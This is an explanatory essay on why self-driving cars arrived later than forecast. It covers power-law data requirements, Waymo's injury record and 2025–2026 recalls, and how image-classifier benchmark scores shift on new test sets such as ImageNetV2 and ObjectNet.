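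The proof also suggests training on the critical events alone, but these are hard to pick out. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint explains that crashes aren't enough, because the network must also be trained on near-misses in which the car did the right thing, and that long stretches of any crash recording are uneventful. Tesla has described a "shadow mode" that looks for moments when a human driver and the software would have acted differently, but Liu and Feng found no published details. Standard methods for rebalancing data can handle classes up to about a thousand times rarer than others, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million.

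Progress makes the shortage worse. A safer car has fewer dangerous moments, so each mile supplies less to learn from.

Liu and Feng are right that rarity alone makes learning slow, and Koopman's equal-frequency lists support this. But two cars with equally rare failures can need very different amounts of testing, depending on how many kinds of failure there are. How often each rare kind of failure occurs determines how much more testing is needed to add another nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

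### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, whose 5.1% error rate became the human score on ImageNet, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described taking a flawless ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thinking the technology was very close. He now explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

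Taken literally, the claim means that the failure rate falls exponentially with work. If work means collecting examples, this is true for a finite list of equally common situations, such as Koopman's. It is false if the frequencies of situations follow a power law, because each additional nine of reliability then multiplies the data needed, and the next nine requires far more data than all the earlier ones combined.

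The two descriptions agree if the inputs grow exponentially. If the data grows by a factor of *g* every year, the missing mass falls by a factor of *g*ᵇ every year, so each nine takes the same time, 1/(*b* log₁₀ *g*) years. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading AI models grew about fourfold a year, or about twelvefold after allowing for more efficient methods. The table applies these rates, and a slower one, to the amount of useful data.

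| Power-law exponent *a* | Data needed for each nine | Years per nine if data double yearly | If they grow fourfold | If they grow twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times as much | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

A team in this position would experience the march of nines as Karpathy describes it, with each nine taking about as long as the last, but each would require far more data. His figures work out at 20 to 30 months per nine. At that pace, if *a* were 2, Tesla's useful data would have had to grow 6- to 16-fold every year. There is no way to check this, because Karpathy was unsure how many nines there had been and didn't say what he was measuring.

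With a heavy tail, the premise that errors keep falling at the same yearly rate therefore depends on exponential growth in data or something equally useful. The laser detector that Oboril and colleagues tested was about five nines short of human drivers. With *a* at 2 and data growing fourfold a year, gaining five nines would take about 17 years, and the developer would end up with ten billion times the data it started with. No one can keep up such growth for that long. If the fleet instead collects data at a constant rate, a company that took five years to reach its present failure rate would need 500 years of data in total to gain the next nine.

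Systems can also improve without new examples. ImageNet's winning error fell more than tenfold in seven years, although the training set hardly grew, because the networks and training methods improved. Computing power can also substitute for data, but it may take a lot of computation to replace a little data. Forethought discusses a well-known 2020 result for language models, in which halving a measure of prediction error took a million times as much computation. That measure isn't a failure rate, so the figure doesn't apply to driving, but it shows how small the exponent of a power law can be.

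### Systems that generalise

The argument so far assumes that a system fails in any situation it hasn't seen. But people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, as Liu and Feng point out, and then cope with most of the strange things they meet. Patel raised this objection with Karpathy, suggesting that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into perception and basic common sense, which developers now get "for free" with large models trained on text and images. He suggested that if someone waves a car down the road in an unusual way, such a model should understand without having seen the gesture before. Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much came for free, and that the models were still fallible and had many gaps.

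Suppose a system generalises well enough to handle a share *s* of the situations it has never met. Its failure rate from unseen situations is then (1 − *s*) times the missing mass. An *s* of 90% adds one nine of reliability, and an *s* of 99% adds two. If *a* is 2, these gains match those from a hundredfold and a ten-thousandfold increase in data. But the missing mass still falls as *n*⁻ᵇ, so each further nine requires the same multiple of data as before. Generalisation reduces the data needed for later nines only if *s* keeps rising as the system learns more.

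In theory, learning reusable rules might reduce the need to see every rare situation. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's memorising learner with networks trained on artificial data built from layers of such rules. Once a network has enough examples to detect the first layer, the remaining layers become easier to find, and the error drops steeply along an S-shaped curve. Similarly, a driver who understands what poles, hands and uniforms mean doesn't need to memorise every combination of them. But some rules are themselves rare, such as a local custom about who goes first at a junction, and a learner still has to wait for examples of those.

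Recent tests of driving models show modest gains on rare situations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a model that reasons in words about causes before it plans a path. It was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than a version that only plans paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which would take about five successive reductions of 35% or eight of 25%.

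*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six published models on a new set of rare scenes without extra training. The planned paths of a later Alpamayo model deviated from the reference by 3.3 on average, against 10 or more for two standard models that don't reason. AutoVLA, another reasoning model, did worst, at 22. The researchers also scored whole manoeuvres, and the best reasoning model had the same median score as the two standard models. Most average scores fell in the range assigned to driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction. The paper describes generalisation to rare scenes as "still limited".

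A simulated test called Fail2Drive puts cars in unfamiliar situations, such as animals crossing or a fully blocked road. According to *BLUE* (2026), a driving model from 2022 succeeded in 31% of them. The paper's own model, which uses language, succeeded in 59%, up from 55% for the model it was built on. Failures fell by about 40% between the 2022 model and the 2026 one, which is again about a fifth of a nine. These are research models, and commercial systems may do much better. The tests also consist only of hard cases, so their failure rates aren't failures per mile. None of the three papers measures whether the benefit of generalisation grows with more data, which would change how much data later nines require.

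Large models can also produce training data for rare events. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary single-camera videos of unusual events into the synchronised views that a car's several cameras would have recorded. Driving models trained on these views were more robust in simulation. The method addresses the shortage that Liu and Feng describe and draws on far more footage than any test fleet has, but it works only for events that someone has filmed. Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations of familiar things but not to be enough.

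A car can also get through a situation it can't interpret safely if it detects that something is unusual, slows down and calls a person for help. Koopman reports that robotaxi companies already rely on remote assistants for this. If a car does this in 99% of unfamiliar situations, it gains two nines of reliability without having learned to handle any of them. But learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained on, and an assistant may need tens of seconds to work out what is happening.

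## Self-driving cars: forecasts, safety record and remaining failures

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether benchmark scores can predict when AI systems will be reliable, because companies announced when the cars would arrive and most of those dates have passed. Driverless taxis now exist and have a strong safety record on injuries, but they arrived years later than the confident forecasts and still operate on a small part of the road network.

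### Forecasts and outcomes

The table sets some well-known forecasts from 2012 to 2018 beside what happened. Waymo began as Google's self-driving project.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2012: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin says ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in some suburbs of Phoenix |
| 2013: Nissan promises several commercially viable self-driving cars by 2020 | Nissan had none on sale by then |
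| August 2016: Ford promises a high-volume car without a steering wheel, for ride-hailing, in 2021 | Ford gave up on the plan and closed Argo AI, which was developing the driving system, in 2022 |
| October 2016: Elon Musk says a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The drive did not take place |
| November 2017: General Motors plans large robotaxi services in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began carrying the public without a driver in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
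| January 2018: the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects no driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, even in a restricted area | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |

The companies' forecasts were all too early. The companies were competing for investors and engineers, which gave them a reason to sound confident. Brooks, who wanted to counter the hype, gave a date about eight years too late on this point, assuming a car that can call a person for help counts as driverless. He also expected that more limited services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and that forecast has not been proved wrong so far.

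Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in a 2015 talk that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. His forecast a year later has proved more accurate. He told an audience in Austin that the technology would probably come first to places with good weather and easy roads, and that the wait could be three to thirty years.

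Forecasts about self-driving cars depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and hours for which developers have designed a vehicle. A forecast about driverless cars somewhere and a forecast about driverless cars everywhere can differ by decades, and most headlines left unclear which was meant. Waymo started in dry suburbs with wide streets and took years to begin carrying paying passengers on freeways.

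Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway service until November 2026.

Cruise lost its robotaxi service after a single crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and regulators also accused the company of withholding part of the crash video. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the service.

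Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026 and more than a million by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In December the company announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this may include supervised driving. Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo's still drove seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

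### Christiano's bet

Company announcements are poor evidence of what informed people believed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, left better evidence. In early 2016 he began offering even-odds bets that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and in April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He made about a dozen such bets and lost them, because only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline.

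Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. Almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. His estimate fell to 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. In 2023, he thought that 30–40% would have been reasonable in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

This is one man's memory of private conversations, and people who accept a bet against a forecast are a self-selected group of sceptics. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists as a group expected driverless cars within a few years.

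The lost bets are weaker evidence of who had the better judgement, because they all concerned the same event and so amount to one trial. A sceptic who gave ten cities a 30% chance gave what happened a 70% chance, while Christiano gave it 40%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by 7 to 4.

In July 2023 Christiano made a new forecast of when the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. The median estimate was two and a half years away, in early 2026. Waymo had either 13 or 15 markets by November 2026, so the forecast can't have been far off.

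### Driving benchmarks and interventions

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often a test driver takes over because the technology failed or safety required it. Google's first report, which covers the period to November 2015, lists about one such intervention per 1,200 miles. The average distance between interventions grew to about 5,100 miles in 2016, 11,000 in 2018, 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. This 24-fold improvement in five years is equivalent to a tenfold improvement, or one more "nine" of reliability, about every 43 months. Karpathy's account of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months per nine.

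The distance dropped to about 8,000 miles in 2021, as Waymo moved much of its testing to the crowded streets of San Francisco. It rose to 17,000 miles in 2022.

Scores on the driving benchmark nuScenes rose steadily over the same years. Its main detection score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a system finds with how accurately it places and measures them. PointPillars scored about 45 in 2019, and leading systems scored about 73 in 2022. The shortfall from a perfect score therefore halved, but Waymo's interventions per mile fell by less than a quarter over that period.

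Neither measure tracks a single system under constant conditions. The benchmark scores come from research models that Waymo doesn't use, and companies have some discretion over which interventions to report. But the comparison does show how products differ from tests. A company that does well on easy streets moves to harder ones, so its failure rate can rise even as its software improves. A forecaster who follows only the benchmark won't see this, because the streets in nuScenes never change.

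### Waymo's injury record

Test drivers' interventions can't be counted in cars that have no driver, so the best evidence about those cars is their crash rate. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes over those miles with the number it would expect from human drivers.

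| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. For the human column, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. Both columns include crashes that were someone else's fault.

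The fair way to compare Waymo with human drivers is also to count crashed vehicles per mile, because Waymo knows only its own cars' miles. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile makes people look almost twice as safe as they are.

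Two choices raise the human injury rate used for comparison. First, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which multiplies the reported rate by about 1.5. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction becomes 74%. Second, the total includes San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is similar in both cities, and leaving San Francisco out gives a reduction of 73%. Making both changes still gives a reduction of about 60%, so Waymo's rate remains well below the human rate, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

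Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. Car age made little difference in a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so no one can calculate their crash rate directly. To match Waymo, they would need to have injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average rate and serious ones at about a twentieth.

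The improvement varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, which can happen even when the car in front stops correctly, against a predicted 169. That is a reduction of only 48%, and rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

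Waymo publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed papers describe the method, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. But the figures combine results from many versions of the software, so a good average over several years can't show that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones. The figures also come from cities with almost no snow.

Tesla's record is too short for a comparison like this. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Even if Tesla's first million unsupervised miles had all been in Austin and free of injury crashes, they would have been only just enough to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was lower than the human one.

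### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo has not published a separate comparison of death rates because it considers its mileage too small. Its mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough to show a death rate no worse than that of human drivers, provided nobody died. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts.

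At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. When the expected number is three, the chance of seeing one or none is about 20%. So even with only one death over that distance, Waymo's true death rate could still be as high as the human one.

The count of serious crashes is more informative. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. At most three of Waymo's crashes can therefore have been fatal, and all three would have to be for Waymo to match the roughly three deaths expected of human drivers. This is decent evidence that Waymo's death rate on city streets is below the human one, but it is rough because the national rate covers all kinds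 of road and because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because people had caused all of these crashes, the test can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

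The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. A missed hazard is more dangerous at freeway speed, and Waymo's worst problems in 2026 were on freeways.

### Failures since autumn 2025

In September 2025 Waymo rolled out software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights to be misclassified as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The recall covered the 3,067 vehicles that ran the faulty software, whether or not they had misbehaved. All had corrected software by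 17 November, without returning to a workshop.

Waymo said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November, after the company announced the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, according to Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

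The later incidents show that the fix didn't remove the problem, but their timing is only weak evidence that it had little effect. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had halved their rate.

A flooded road led to another recall. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes an interim remedy. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

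Construction zones on freeways have been harder to handle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo suspended freeway driving, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and updated its software to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority over other hazards. It began restoring freeway service on 25 June.

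The problem came back in the autumn. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A Waymo also tried to pass highway police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere. Paoletto reports that Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to California's freeways.

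Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles by Rivers's count. One concerned the closed lanes, for which Waymo did not yet have a final remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its software to address this problem on 6 November.

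Several of these failures came in clusters, with five cars on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so if one misreads a road layout, the next is likely to misread it too, whereas a second human driver may well get it right. Errors can therefore be correlated across a whole fleet as well as across video frames, and a per-mile average does not show this.

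### Which part of the task failed

The fourth premise behind the forecasts was that driving is mostly a matter of recognition. If so, most of the remaining failures should be failures of seeing. The table separates failures of seeing (detecting what is there), interpreting (working out what it means and what others will do) and deciding (choosing an action).

| Failure | What the car got right | What went wrong | Stage |
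|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's pedestrian, 2023 | Registered a collision | Took it for a side impact and pulled over | Interpreting |
| School buses, 2025 | Slowed or stopped for the bus | Concluded that it was blocking the bus | Interpreting, then deciding |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected the water | Slowed but didn't stop | Deciding |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Unclear | Did not recognise closure signs | Seeing or interpreting |
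| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | Missed the construction zone or gave other hazards priority | Any of the three |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Followed the officer's signals | Did not keep following them once the officer was out of view | Interpreting |

Only the failures on the Phoenix ramps look much like failures on a perception benchmark, and even there the cars may have detected the signs without determining that they applied. Drawing a perfect box around every object would not have prevented the school-bus and flood failures. The construction filing has "and/or" between failing to recognise a zone and setting the wrong priority, so Waymo may have had both problems.

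A seventh case fits none of the categories so far. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Since sensors can't detect a child through a parked vehicle, but a car can slow down where children are likely to be, the question is whether the Waymo should have been going more slowly.

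The evidence counts against the fourth premise, with some reservations. The sample is small, the filings are brief, and the failures are those that remained after more than a decade of work, during which developers made perception much better with laser scanners, radar and more data. Recognition may have gone from being most of the job in 2012 to a minority of it by 2026. That change would still have misled forecasters, because they used progress on recognition to estimate when the whole job would be finished.

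### Causes of the delay

The pandemic accounts for little of the delay. Waymo suspended its Phoenix service in March 2020 and opened driverless rides to the public there in October. The pandemic hurt demand for shared rides for longer, but Musk's and GM's deadlines had both passed before it began.

Regulation delayed driverless cars more in some places than in others. Arizona allowed them with few formalities, yet Waymo's public driverless service there started only in 2020, and in a small area. California approved paid driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco in August 2023, nearly three years later. The permit process and the difficulty of San Francisco's streets each explain part of that gap. If regulation had been the main obstacle, Arizona should have had widespread driverless cars years earlier.

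Proving safety slowed companies down, but less than Kalra and Paddock's figures might suggest, because neither state demanded statistical proof of a low death rate before letting cars drive without a human driver. Companies added areas and kinds of road as they gained confidence. Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025, and the state stopped those rides a year later.

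Some developers withdrew because slow progress made the work too expensive. When Ford closed Argo AI, its chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. GM gave similar reasons for leaving the robotaxi business. A company has to pay for cars, sensors, engineers and support staff for years while a small service area brings in little money. Several developers might eventually have reached today's level of reliability, but most ran out of money or patience first.

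Remote assistance, by contrast, brought deployment forward. When a Waymo requests help from a person, its own software keeps control of the driving. Waymo says this help is part of why it could expand safely. Its safety data don't show how often cars request help, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the cars would be without it. The arrangement works best when requests arrive one at a time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation, and that so many did so at once that responses were delayed.

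The remaining explanation, the long tail of rare situations, probably accounts for most of the technical delay, though the recalls suggest that the tail is more than a list of strange events. School buses and roadworks are common, but the arrangement of cones, signs, vehicles and people varies, much as in Koopman's example of the hand on the stop sign. Koopman's assumption that developers can fix a problem once they have seen it was also too optimistic, at least on freeways. Waymo recorded 13 entries into construction zones in April and May, updated every car in June, and recorded 11 incidents in closed lanes between October and 9 November.

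## What a test score says about new data

The third premise behind the forecasts was that test data resembles the data a system receives in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train and test a system and the data it receives in use, such as photos from a new camera, speech in an unfamiliar accent or a picture of a chair lying on its side. Its effect is hard to isolate on the road, because companies change their software and the streets where they operate at the same time. With photographs, researchers can keep a trained system fixed and change only the pictures. Even a slight shift can raise a good classifier's error rate by more than half, but it often leaves the ranking of classifiers almost unchanged.

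### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and showed them to online workers in grids of 48. For each class, the workers selected the pictures that contained an object of that class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The researchers sampled new pictures so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original test, removed mislabelled ones by hand, and kept ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

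Every model tested did worse on the new pictures, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model, a 2018 system, fell from 96% to 90% in top-5 accuracy, which is in the range of the 2013 and 2014 competition winners. The table gives top-1 accuracy for four systems.

| System | Original test | New test | New error rate ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older method, not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 1.2 |
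| AlexNet (the Toronto network of 2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 1.5 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 |

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test as on the old one. For all of them, accuracy on the new test was close to 1.11 times accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one.

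Later models gained more accuracy on the new pictures than on the old test pictures. This is evidence against the common suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures through years of reuse. If they had, later models would have been tuned more and should have gained less on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a loss from tuning that is the same for every model. Chance can't explain the drop in accuracy on the new pictures, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point.

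Better models lost slightly fewer accuracy points. But reliability depends on failure rates, and the last column shows that these rose by a larger factor for better models. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern at lower error rates in their other experiment, which used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The error rate of one older method, which isn't a deep network, rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, just under double, while the best model's rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, nearly triple.

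### Why the new pictures were harder

Recht and colleagues also made an easier version of the new test from the ten pictures in each class that workers selected most often. Models scored 2 points higher on it than on the original test, and 14 points higher than on the matched version. Both new versions used correctly labeled pictures from the same pool of Flickr candidates. The choice of pictures therefore affected scores about as much as all the progress among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models tuned to match it.

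In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in how Recht's team had matched the two test sets. Recht's team used only about ten workers to estimate each picture's selection frequency, which made the estimates noisy. The Flickr candidates were mostly poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's pictures, which had already been filtered. If eight out of ten workers select a poor candidate, that count is probably high by chance, and another ten workers would select it less often. Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers and got average selection frequencies of 85% for the original test and 81% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

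Pictures with several correct labels may also explain part of the drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models and accepted any valid label as a correct answer. The drop shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 models lost less than one point. They counted several valid labels on 48% of the new pictures and 16% of the old ones, but the labels for the two tests came from different relabelling projects. Shankar and colleagues, who labelled a sample from each test themselves, found 34% and 30%. If the new test was simply labelled more generously, accepting any of its labels hides part of a real drop.

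The new test was probably harder by accident, and that may explain most of the drop in accuracy. This is a good defence of the models, but it does not justify assuming that a test score predicts accuracy on new data. A careful team tried to copy the test, and accuracy still fell by about as much as it had risen in five years of progress. In most applications, nobody checks beforehand that people would agree on what a picture shows. On CIFAR-10, people also did about as well on the new pictures that models found hardest as on the old ones.

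### Household objects in unusual positions

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested a much larger shift. They paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph things in their own homes. Software randomly assigned each worker a room, a camera angle and one of 50 ways to turn the object, so a chair might be photographed on its back in a bathroom. The 50,000 pictures that passed checks cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. In some ways the pictures are easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually in the centre with little in front of it.

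On the shared classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right with one guess. Seven people scored around 95% in a preliminary test that asked which objects were in the picture. ResNet-152's accuracy varied between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. Most of the lost accuracy came back when the researchers kept only the favourable conditions.

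Some of the gap came from clutter around the objects. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), cropped each picture to the object and raised the scores by 20 to 30 points, but a gap of at least 15 points remained.

### Shortcuts

Most of ImageNet's chair photos show chairs standing upright in rooms where chairs belong. So a network can do well on ImageNet by learning what usually surrounds a chair, or how a chair looks from the front. These features are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the right answer in the training and test data but not in general.

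*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

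At least three rules fit the training pictures: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test, however large, can't distinguish these rules, because its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same coincidences. Changing the system's design sometimes rules out a shortcut. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position here. But someone has to notice the shortcut first, and many are less obvious than position. One pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

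### Equal scores, different models

Models trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how a training procedure can also produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. The paper calls such a procedure underspecified.

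They illustrate this with epidemic forecasts. Early case counts show how fast infections are growing, but not how infectious the disease is or how long it lasts. If each patient infects β people a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average, the early growth rate is β − 1/*D*. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and *D* = 5, so the early data fit both equally well. But in the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with 15% at the peak of the second.

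D'Amour and colleagues trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting parameters. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so some copies got about 15% right and others about 25%. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures.

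Two of the 50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet's pictures and 51% of ObjectNet's. Retraining a system could therefore change its behaviour on unusual pictures without changing its test score.

The random seed had a much smaller effect on average accuracy for natural photographs. On ObjectNet, the copies averaged 26% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The seed changed which objects each copy got wrong but had little effect on the total number of errors.

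### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for benchmarks comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained many models on one set of data, scored each on two tests, one from the same source and one from a different source, and plotted one score against the other. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods, which compare a picture with stored examples, to the best neural networks.

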